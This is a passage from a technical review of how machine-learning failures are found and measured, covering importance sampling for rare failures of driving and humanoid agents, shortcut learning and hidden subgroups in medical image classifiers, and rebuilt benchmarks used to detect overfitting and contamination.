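where cᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it succeeds.

Suppose a car meets a wet hairpin bend once in 10,000 runs, crashes there 10% of the time, and never crashes anywhere else. Its failure rate is 1 in 100,000, so a thousand random runs have a 99% chance of including no crashes. If testers choose the hairpin half the time, they see a crash about every 20 runs. To correct for choosing it so often, they weight each crash by the hairpin's normal frequency divided by its frequency in testing, which is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. A thousand runs produce about 50 crashes, whose weights add up to 0.01. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00001, which matches the original failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

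Real testers do not know where the hairpin is, so they use the predictor to choose q. If f(x) is the true probability of failure from start x, the estimate varies least when q(x) is proportional to p(x) × √f(x). Because of the square root, testers should favour a start with a 1% chance of failure over one with a 0.01% chance by a factor of 10, not 100. Uesato and colleagues draw ordinary random starts, accept each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability, and run the agent only on those they accept.

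They measured how many runs it took to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. The driving agent needed 750 runs instead of 11,000, and the humanoid agent 15,000 instead of 510,000. These reductions, about 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than those for the search, because a search can stop at the first failure while an estimate has to account for every kind of failure.

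### A failure region that the sampler misses

The formula is correct on average only if q(x) is above zero wherever the agent can fail. Suppose the car also crashes 10% of the time when the sun is low, which again happens once in 10,000 runs. Its true failure rate is then 2 in 100,000. If the sampler never chooses low sun, a thousand runs still produce about 50 crashes, all on the hairpin, and the estimate is still 1 in 100,000. The error can't be detected from these results. The usual 95% interval would run from about 0.7 to 1.3 in 100,000, which excludes the true rate, and more runs would only narrow it around the wrong value.

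One partial remedy is a defensive mixture, in which some runs always come from the ordinary distribution, as in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026). If half the runs are reserved for the hairpin and the other half are ordinary random draws, low sun can occur and no weight exceeds 2. The estimate is then correct on average, but a low-sun crash happens only once in 200,000 runs. A batch of a thousand runs has a 99.5% chance of containing no such crash, and if it contains one, the estimate rises to about 100 times the true rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a paper on language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

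Another approach is to look for several failure regions from the start. Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, train a group of samplers together and reward them for differing, so that they spread out instead of all settling on the same region. The method does not require knowing the number or location of the regions in advance. It should make a second region easier to find, but it cannot prove that no others exist.

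Uesato and colleagues argue that their sampler covered all the important failures, because their estimates would have varied wildly if it had missed any. This is convincing for their two tasks, since they had measured the true rates separately with 5 million random driving runs and 20 million humanoid runs. Developers who could do that many runs would not need the method. Without those runs, a stable estimate may just mean that the sampler has missed the same failures every time.

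### Whether strong agents fail where weak ones did

The predictor is useful only if the weaker agents' failures resemble those of the final agent. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with an ideal case in which the probability of failure is a product:

f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ)

Here g(x) is the difficulty of the start and h(θ) is the weakness of the agent. If an early agent fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, it provides examples of difficult starts 1,000 times as fast. The predictor can be wrong about h, because the error multiplies every prediction by the same number, which doesn't change their order and cancels out of the importance weights.

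The assumption is reasonable when the difficulty comes from the task. A sharp bend leaves any driver less room for error, and an off-balance pose is hard for any controller of the same body. The assumption is less reasonable when the agent's improvement causes the failure. Suppose that weak agents drive slowly and always get through a gentle S-bend, while the final agent has learned to take it at full speed and occasionally hits the wall. Every recorded attempt at that bend succeeds, so the predictor rates it as safe. If it gives the S-bend a one-in-a-million chance of failure and a hairpin 1%, the square-root rule favours the hairpin by a factor of 100. A search that runs only the track rated riskiest out of 1,000 would almost never choose the S-bend.

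Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of earlier versions. Their humanoid predictor offers some protection by giving higher failure probabilities to poses unlike any in the training record. This helps with unfamiliar starts but not with the S-bend, which is familiar and has no recorded failures. They also suggest running random tests in parallel, which at most doubles the amount of testing. That is worth doing, but it would find a new failure no faster than ordinary random testing.

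There is good evidence that agents do not improve steadily during training. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different points in training and found that later versions were not always more reliable. Random testing could not rank the versions, because 36 of the 50 never failed in the tests. The predictor helped select a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have selected.

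Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, tried the method on a simulated car that learns to brake before an obstacle. The predictor's performance varied a lot, which they attribute to this uneven progress. On average, it still found failures in 36 runs instead of 22,252 on a road with a patch of different friction, and in 6 instead of 10,738 on a uniform road.

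They also trained a generative model, which learns what past failures had in common and produces new starting conditions like them. It took an average of 4 runs to find each failure on the road with the patch, but 3,991 on the uniform road. Vardhan and Sztipanovits explain that the model does worse when the failures in the training record are far from those of the final agent. When they alternated between the generative model and the predictor, and updated the model after each new failure, the averages were 5 and 3 runs.

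New failures are also common when developers update a system. *ContinualDrive* (2026) follows two learned driving planners, the programs that choose a car's path, through a series of updates. In one of its two traffic settings, PlanTF went from passing a scenario to failing it 146 times, and from failing to passing 56 times, out of 672 comparisons. For Diffusion Planner, the figures were 107 and 23. The updates did not necessarily make the planners stronger, so these results don't directly test the assumption, but they show that an earlier version's failures can be a poor guide to a later version's.

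The robotaxi company Waymo has used the assumption that one planner's failures help predict another's. *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (2022) describes a model trained on the simulated collisions and near misses of several development planners to predict which recorded driving situations are difficult. Developers then use the model to choose training examples for a substantially different planner. Training on several planners makes the model less likely to learn the quirks of one. Mistakes matter less here than in a safety estimate, because missing a difficult situation only makes training less efficient.

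### Adversarial traffic

A driving test involves a starting condition and a long sequence of decisions by other road users. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues extended importance sampling to these decisions. The other vehicles normally behave like human drivers in recorded traffic, but at selected moments a neural network makes one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in. To calculate a run's weight, the testers divide the probability of each manoeuvre in normal traffic by its probability in the test, then multiply these ratios together.

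Most moments on a road carry no risk of a crash, so the network can't learn from them how to cause one. Feng and colleagues removed these moments from the training data. In one experiment, this cut 99.3% of the time steps. The network trained on the rest learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.32% of runs in the adversarial traffic and 0.000016% in normal traffic, so each adversarial crash counted on average as about 0.00005 of a crash in normal traffic. To estimate the crash rate to within 30%, the testers needed about 91,000 runs of 400 metres in adversarial traffic, compared with 190 million in normal traffic, or about 2,100 times as many. They also tested a real car on two tracks while feeding it simulated traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other,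 and calculated that normal traffic would have required more than 20 million on each.

A sampler that finds many failures can still miss others and give a failure rate that is too low. When Feng and colleagues trained the network on traffic that the network itself controlled, it caused more and more crashes, but the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed policy that kept exploring.

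The same adversarial traffic, without retraining, also gave an accurate estimate for a second driving model, about 1,000 times faster than normal traffic. This is encouraging, although only two models were tested. The tests varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, so the estimate cannot include failures that depend on weather or other untested conditions. Feng and colleagues suggest adding these later.

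### Methods that correct themselves during testing

More recent methods rely less on old failures. In *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, also from Waymo, Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024) warn that importance samplers built around known failures are bad at finding new ones. Their method fits a statistical model to the results so far and chooses the next simulations from common situations whose outcome is still uncertain. On recorded real-world driving, it found ten times as many problems as random or importance sampling.

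In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In their simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of its position. The planner had no collisions in 2,000 random runs, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.15%.

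They then used diffusion-based failure sampling, which keeps the 30% of error patterns that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a generative model to produce more like them, and repeats. Near misses guide the search, so it does not need a weaker planner. After 1,000 training runs, the method caused nine collisions in 300 tests. Warner and colleagues classed five as planner failures and four as unavoidable because the truck could not have braked hard enough. Adaptive stress testing caused collisions in about 95% of its runs, but those collisions were less probable and tended to follow a single pattern. The team based the position errors on an assumed limit on sensor accuracy, not on measurements, and did not check whether the failures occur in a real truck.

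Testers can also measure how well failures carry over from one system to another. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) use a substitute that is easier to test, such as a rough simulator or a related agent, to predict where the target system will fail. They compare the two as testing proceeds and give the substitute's results less weight where the correlation is weak. Their method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods.

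The substitute itself contributed more when the correlation was higher. In a driving task where the correlation was only about 0.15 in the failure regions, the substitute added little. In a task of detecting vehicles in street images, the substitute was a set of synthetic copies of the images. The correlation there was about 0.5, and the method found about 70% more failures than it did without the substitute. A competing method assumed that every failure would carry over, and it missed failures that occurred only in the target.

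An earlier study shows how much a few real tests can add to simulation. In *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024) first used simulations to predict when a robot arm would fail to push a block into place and when a small racing car would leave its course. They then ran the real arm 20 times and the real car 30 times under conditions that had looked safe in simulation.

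In 20 new tests of the arm, the original predictor identified one of nine failures, and the updated one identified eight, with one more false alarm. For the car, the share of failures identified rose from 36% to 100%. Most of the new failures came from the arm's limited reach and the car's sideways slip at speed, which the simulators did not model. Each experiment varied only two conditions, so a few dozen runs could cover the space reasonably well. The tracks in Uesato and colleagues' driving task have twelve dimensions, so testing them at the same density would take millions of runs.

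## Medical image classifiers with equal test scores and different failures

Uesato and colleagues could test their agents on any track or starting pose, but developers of medical image classifiers cannot generate new patients. They usually train a model on most of a collection of past images and test it on the rest. These held-out images come from the same hospitals and scanners as the training images, so the held-out score is a poor guide to the conditions in which the model will fail.

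### Ten copies of one classifier

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained ten copies of a classifier for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. All ten started from a network already trained on everyday photographs and were then trained on the same pictures of the back of the eye. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting values for this second stage of training.

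The team scored the ten copies by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model gives a random diseased image a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The copies had similar AUCs on 3,712 held-out images. In a stress test on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data, the AUCs varied more than the smaller number of images could explain (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave nearly identical risk estimates for the four familiar camera types but clearly different ones for the new camera.

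A similar experiment with ten copies of a skin-condition classifier was less conclusive. The team compared the copies' accuracy across skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). Accuracy varied most between copies on types II and IV. Accuracy on small groups varies more by chance, so the team shuffled the skin-type labels to measure how much it would vary on random groups of the same size. Chance easily explained the variation for type II (p = 0.29) but less easily for type IV (p = 0.03). D'Amour and colleagues call this result exploratory, which is fair because they tested four skin types, and chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 11% of the time.

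The evidence from everyday photographs is stronger because the team could train more copies. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, all scored close to 75.9%. On average, two copies disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs and on 50.9% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows the same kinds of object in unusual positions. Copies of a much larger classifier trained on more data disagreed less often, on 9.4% and 25.3% of images respectively.

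### Why the held-out score cannot separate the copies

The cause is underspecification, in which the training data are compatible with many models that behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate it with a standard model of an epidemic. An infection spreads at a rate β per day and each patient stays infectious for D days. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of cases grows at the rate

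growth rate = β − 1/D

Early case counts reveal only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β is 0.3 and D is 10 days and when β is 0.7 and D is 2 days. Both versions fit the early data perfectly and would pass a test on held-out counts from the same weeks. But the version with the longer infection predicts that 30% of the population will be ill at the peak, while the other predicts under 5%.

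A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers instead of two, so its training data leave far more of its behaviour undetermined. The held-out retinal images include none from the new camera, so a copy's results on that camera cannot affect its score. A larger test set would include more images of rare conditions, but still none from the new camera. The test can miss these differences even if developers have not overfitted to the test set by using it repeatedly.

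### Shortcuts that raise the test score

The copies that did badly with the new camera scored no better or worse than the others on the held-out retinal test. Sometimes the worse model scores higher on a held-out test, because the test contains the same misleading clues as the training data, like the snow in the photographs of bears. Relying on such clues is called shortcut learning.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from both combined, but 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from the NIH alone. On X-rays from a third system, in Indiana, its AUC was 0.815.

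The combined score was higher because the hospital itself helped predict pneumonia. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital in more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two systems. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image, but most parts of a typical NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

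To test whether the pneumonia classifier used this information, the team trained new versions on sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
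| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the classifier did on held-out data from the same hospitals. In the most uneven sets, 99% of the pneumonia cases came from one hospital, while the healthy patients were split almost equally. A model that recognised only the hospital would have an AUC of about 0.76 on those sets, higher than the 0.739 of the classifier that had to read the X-rays. Developers choosing by held-out score would therefore pick the model that recognised only the hospital. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that hospital system had only 39 pneumonia cases, but all four uneven versions of the classifier did significantly worse there than on data from their own hospitals.

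Training and using a model in one hospital does not remove the problem. A network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from those taken on its wards without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. Zech and colleagues learned only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. Conditions can also change over time. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 classifier's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of X-rays from the same institution, collected over a period that ended almost a year later.

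A shortcut that works in every hospital can also make a model less useful. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had one. The classifier's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Its positive results were correct 90% of the time when there was a drain and 60% when there was not.

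The patients without drains are the ones who need the diagnosis, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill. But the test images came from the same archive as the training images, so a model that detected only drains would find four out of five cases. The untreated patients are a hidden subgroup, a group that the data doesn't label and on which the model does worse.

### Searching for hidden subgroups

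A radiologist on Oakden-Rayner's team discovered the problem by looking through the classifier's mistakes and noticing how many of the missed cases had no drain. Radiologists can also list important subgroups in advance and label them. When the team did this for a hip-fracture classifier with an AUC of 0.994, it detected 98% of all fractures but only 90% of subtle ones. Listing subgroups misses any that nobody thinks of, and looking through mistakes depends on someone recognising the pattern.

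Slice-discovery methods automate part of this search. (A slice is a subgroup of the data.) Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a typical one, which covers the first three of these steps:

1. Embed the images. A network trained on pictures and captions, such as CLIP, turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar images have similar embeddings, and so do images and the phrases that describe them.
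2. Cluster them. An algorithm looks for groups of images that are alike and on which the classifier makes the same kind of mistake.
3. Describe each cluster. The program averages the cluster's embeddings, subtracts the average for the class, and picks the closest phrase from a list of thousands.
4. Test the description. People collect new images that match it and check whether the classifier really does worse on them.

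For the second step, Domino fits a statistical model that maximises

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × [P(yᵢ | j) × P(ŷᵢ | j)]^γ

Here j is a cluster, zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ is its true label and ŷᵢ is the classifier's prediction. Increasing γ puts more weight on grouping similar mistakes and less on grouping similar images.

To measure how well this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues planted failures in 1,235 settings, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They made a subgroup rare in the training data, gave it wrong labels, or introduced a misleading correlation like the one with chest drains. Domino recovered 36% of the planted subgroups, while earlier methods recovered at most 23%. In the photograph settings, it ranked the correct name first for 35 to 41% of the planted subgroups, depending on the type of failure.

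*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) compares four methods, including Domino. The methods found 43 to 88% of the failures planted in simple drawings of shapes, but only 9 to 48% of those planted in real photographs, even with a more lenient definition of success. All four did worse when a model had several failures, often because they merged two into one. In the drawings, 2 to 9% of the groups they reported matched no planted failure. The study could not measure this rate for photographs, because a model may have other failures there that nobody planted.

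The methods also have mixed results on medical images. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) planted failures in small classifiers of chest X-rays and measured how many of the top ten images in a discovered group belonged to the planted subgroup. They compared this with the subgroup's share of all misclassified images.

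| Planted failure | All mistakes, no clustering | Images only | Images and metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading correlation with tubes and other devices | 47% | 57% | 64% |
| Side views rare in training | 30% | 62% | 76% |
| Wrong labels on front views | 67% | 67% | 69% |

Clustering helped a lot with rare views but hardly at all with wrong labels. Metadata made the rare views easier to find because it recorded the view. Liu and colleagues also scored only the best of up to five groups from each classifier, and an auditor who did not know the answer could not tell which group was best.

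### False leads

A group can look convincing and still mislead people. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) carried out the fourth step, testing descriptions on further images. They showed 15 computing students groups of photographs on which a classifier had done badly and asked what the photographs in each group had in common. They then collected photographs that matched each description and counted the description as correct if the classifier's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the whole class.

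Of the 136 descriptions they could test, 51% were correct. That included 73% of those for groups from Domino, 49% for groups from a method called PlaneSpot, and 35% for random selections of mistakes. Only Domino was significantly better than the random selections. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a group were no more likely to be correct than the others. The three students who saw each group all gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups.

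Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods mislead people because they are designed to collect mistakes. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of snow-covered stop signs, about the same share as for other stop signs. A method that gathers mostly the 20% the classifier missed would make snow look like the cause of the errors. A developer who believed this might spend months collecting pictures of snow. Testing each description on new images is therefore essential, even when the group looks obvious.

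### Searching by altering images

Slice discovery can find only groups that exist in the images testers already have. Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024), in *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, instead trained a reinforcement-learning agent to alter images until a classifier failed. The agent looks at a photograph and chooses one of 125 combinations of rotation, darkening and colour saturation. Its reward is

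K × ln[s / (1 − s + c)] if the classifier is wrong, or −1 if it is right

where s is the highest probability that the classifier gives to any class, K is a scaling factor and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence earns about 11 times as much as one given with 60%. A wrong answer with less than 50% confidence earns a negative reward, so the search favours confident mistakes.

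The agent first jumps between distant combinations to find areas where failures are common. Testers then choose an area, and the agent explores it in small steps. It loses points for each step, which teaches it to find the smallest change that causes a failure. The resulting map shows which combinations cause failures, which do not, and which the agent has rarely tried.

Testers could try all 125 combinations on a sample of photographs, so the method makes more sense when there are too many to try. The search Lee and colleagues used for aircraft took into account how probable each condition was, but this method's reward does not. Sagar and colleagues ask a person to choose which failures matter, for example by ignoring snow if a car will be used in a tropical city, and then retrain the model on those failures. The search also covers only the alterations its designers included, so an agent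 that can only rotate and darken X-rays will never discover a problem with chest drains.

### Hidden subgroups in recent X-ray studies

Hidden subgroups are still a problem. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) examined a classifier for enlarged hearts using one of the most thoroughly labelled collections of chest X-rays. The classifier's accuracy ranged from 80 to 94% across groups based on recorded information, such as age, sex and the angle of the X-ray. A version of Domino that does not use the true labels found 15 other groups, with accuracies from 61 to 92%.

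In the worst group, the classifier detected 98% of enlarged hearts but recognised only 2% of normal ones. This was the only group whose AUC differed significantly from that of the other images, and Bissoto and colleagues found no recorded characteristic that explained the classifier's overconfidence in it. However, their method groups images partly by the classifier's predictions, and this group seems to consist almost entirely of images that the classifier called enlarged. The overall figures imply that only about 60% of all such predictions were correct, so the group's 61% accuracy is unsurprising. The large gap in accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of a hidden subgroup than it first appears.

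The second-worst group is more informative. Many of its patients had pacemakers, which suggests that the classifier had learned to associate pacemakers with enlarged hearts. The team retrained the classifier to do better on this group, without using pacemaker labels. Its balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases (the average of its accuracy on diseased and healthy patients) rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. This is promising, but the team had only 200 labelled images for testing, so the improvement could be due to chance. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that such repair methods typically assume that developers already know the relevant groups, so slice discovery has to identify them.

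Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, grouped X-rays by how much of each image consists of fine detail and how much of broad areas of light and dark, rather than by the classifier's predictions. AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups with the same sizes and proportions of disease, in some cases nearly twice as much. This held for three classifier designs, so the failures depend on properties of the image that hospitals do not normally record.

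These three designs and the one Liu and colleagues used all date from before 2020. The studies show that the problem persists in classifiers that researchers train today, but they are weaker evidence about the newest kinds of model.

### Flagging likely failures without a diagnosis

Measuring a classifier's accuracy on a group of patients requires images with known diagnoses. A hospital that uses the classifier does not have a known diagnosis for each new patient, so it would help to know which predictions are likely to be wrong. The simplest method is to send an image to a doctor when the classifier is unsure. Another is to train several copies with different seeds and flag the images on which they disagree. This second method uses underspecification, since the photograph classifiers in D'Amour and colleagues' study disagreed much more often on unusual images.

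Halimi and colleagues' method can flag X-rays with unusual profiles. Their classifier often did worse on such X-rays, but in some cases it did better, so developers still need diagnoses to find out whether a classifier does worse on the flagged images.

Low uncertainty does not always mean low risk either, according to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the US. Its researchers helped develop PAGER, a method for detecting failures in models that predict a number, such as a temperature, instead of a category. PAGER combines the model's uncertainty with a score that measures whether a prediction is consistent with the training data. It detected failures better than methods that use uncertainty alone.

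All these methods can miss a failure when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose a collapsed-lung classifier has learned to detect chest drains. It may classify an untreated patient as healthy with high confidence, and copies trained on the same images may all do the same. The X-ray would not look unusual, because most chest X-rays show no drain. Even a check against the training data could fail, since nearly all the training images without a drain show no collapsed lung.

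Hospitals can find such failures by having radiologists check a sample of the classifier's high-confidence predictions. Once they know a group is at risk of these failures, they can send everyone in it to a doctor, whatever the classifier's confidence. Bissoto and colleagues recommend this for a group of mostly men with a high body mass index, in which their classifier detected only 10% of enlarged hearts.

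## Rebuilt benchmarks: measuring how far test scores overstate performance

Held-out scores are a poor guide to how a model will do with unfamiliar scanners or hospitals, but they should at least predict how it will do on more data of the same kind. Adaptive overfitting can make even that prediction unreliable, especially on benchmarks, the public tests that many developers reuse for years.

Researchers can check whether a test's scores overstate performance by building a new test with the same method and running the same models on both. If the models do worse on the new test, either the old scores were too high or the new items are harder. Comparing many models helps to tell which, because if the old scores were too high, the models that developers tuned most heavily on the old test should lose the most.

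### How much selection can inflate a score

Suppose that 1,000 candidate models all have a true accuracy of 90% and that developers score them on the same 1,000 test items. Luck spreads the scores around 90% with a standard deviation of

σ = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.95 percentage points

If the models' errors are roughly independent, the best of 1,000 scores is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the true value. The top-scoring model therefore scores about 93%, 3 points too high, even though it is no better than the others.

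A larger test reduces the excess more than a shorter list of candidates does. With 10,000 items the excess falls to about 1 point, while cutting the candidates from 1,000 to 100 only reduces it to 2.4. The excess is also smaller when the candidates are similar, because chance tends to raise or lower their scores together. If the correlation between their scores is 0.75, the excess halves from about 3 points to about 1.5.

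Developers who use earlier scores to design the next candidate can overfit much more. On a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, someone could submit 1,000 sheets of random answers, reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, and then take the majority answer to each question. The final sheet would score about 79% on that test and 50% on any other. In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt explain that the usual error estimates no longer hold on competition leaderboards because submissions depend on earlier scores. They propose publishing a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best.

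Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Analysts can use the training data freely but can query the held-out data only through an algorithm. If a result is about the same on both sets, the algorithm returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out items. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. This provably prevents overfitting up to a limit. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set.

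### ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Most benchmarks have no such protection. By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years tuning image classifiers on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, and CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of very small ones. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) rebuilt both tests with new images from the original sources, following the original labelling instructions. The new tests have 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

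Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. (Their first attempt at CIFAR-10, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), had found drops of 4 to 10.)

| Test and model | Old accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, basic ResNet | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% |
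| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Recht and colleagues divide each drop into three parts:

old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap comes from reusing the old test, and the distribution gap comes from differences between the old and new images. Sampling error is at most about 1 point with 10,000 images, which is too small to explain the drops.

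The results are evidence against adaptive overfitting, which should make progress on the old test look better than progress on the new one. Each extra point on the old test went with 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test, and the ranking of the models barely changed. Overfitting from model selection should also be small, because the original ImageNet test used here has 50,000 images. Even choosing the best of a million independent models with 80% accuracy would add less than a point to the score.

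That leaves the distribution gap. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test to see how much accuracy depends on the choice of images. At least ten paid workers had judged whether each candidate image showed the intended class. On average, 71% of workers said that an image from the original test showed its intended class.

| How the team chose new images | Average share of workers picking an image | Average change in accuracy |
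|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Picked by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Picked most often in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three versions contain correctly labelled images from the same source, yet average accuracy varies by 14 points. Slightly harder images could explain the whole drop. But the version that best matched the original had the largest drop, so the experiment does not prove that they did. The match is only rough, because many of the shares come from about ten workers each. The team also could not identify what made the new images harder.

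Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the test could have lowered every model's new score by about the same amount, which their comparison would not detect. The slopes above 1 are also weaker evidence than they look, because good models bunch together near 100% on an easy test and a harder test spreads them out, which could hide a little overfitting. Even so, the stable ranking is strong evidence that a decade of tuning produced real progress.

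### 120 Kaggle competitions

Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, provides a cleaner experiment. It usually splits each test set at random into a public part, whose scores competitors see during the competition, and a private part, whose scores decide the winner. Because the split is random, both parts come from the same distribution, and the difference between the two scores mostly reflects adaptive overfitting and chance.

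*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al.) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the two scores rose together almost one for one. Among the top 10% of submissions, which should be the most overfitted, the gaps were typically about a point or less. A stricter statistical test showed more discrepancies than chance would produce, so there was probably some overfitting, but it was small.

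The exceptions had other explanations: one competition's split was not random, another had about 4,000 test items but only seven human subjects, and three had a public or private part with between 90 and 209 items. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test items as protection. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also reports that public and private scores generally move in parallel.

Some competitions had so many public test items that a large effect was very unlikely. The most popular had 249,344 public items and 35,247 submissions, so picking the best of 35,247 equally good models would add less than half a point to the public score. A speech-recognition competition is more informative because it had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public items. At 90% accuracy, selection could have added about 2 points, yet the top submissions scored slightly higher on the private items than on the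 public ones.

Kaggle competitors also have a reason to avoid overfitting that a company advertising a benchmark score does not, because only the private score counts in the end. This objection applies less to the ImageNet result, since researchers published scores on the same images they had used for tuning. Together, the two studies are good evidence that choosing between models by their scores on a reasonably large test usually inflates the score very little.

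### New questions for language models

Language models can overfit more directly. ImageNet researchers mostly learned only how their models scored, but a language model's training data can contain the test questions and their answers, which is called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes, including copies of the test files, blog posts that discuss the solutions, and developers who deliberately add test items. Filters that remove exact copies can miss paraphrases and translations.

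Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, applied the rebuilding experiment to GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without any help from language models. They then checked that the two sets were equally hard:

- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
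- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.
- Two language models from before GSM8k's publication did about equally well on both sets.

These checks make a drop much easier to interpret than the drop on ImageNet. The worst models lost about 8 points. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time lost little or none. With tests of this size, a drop of 2 or 3 points in a single model could be chance, but a consistent drop across a family is less likely to be.

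Memorisation explains only part of this. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to lose more points on the new problems, but the relationship was moderate. One of the most overfitted models assigned the text a fairly low probability, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training had indirectly revealed the correct reasoning. The Llemma models showed almost no overfitting, even though their training data included a few GSM8k problems. Overfitted models could still reason. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

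### Altered tasks and brittle skill

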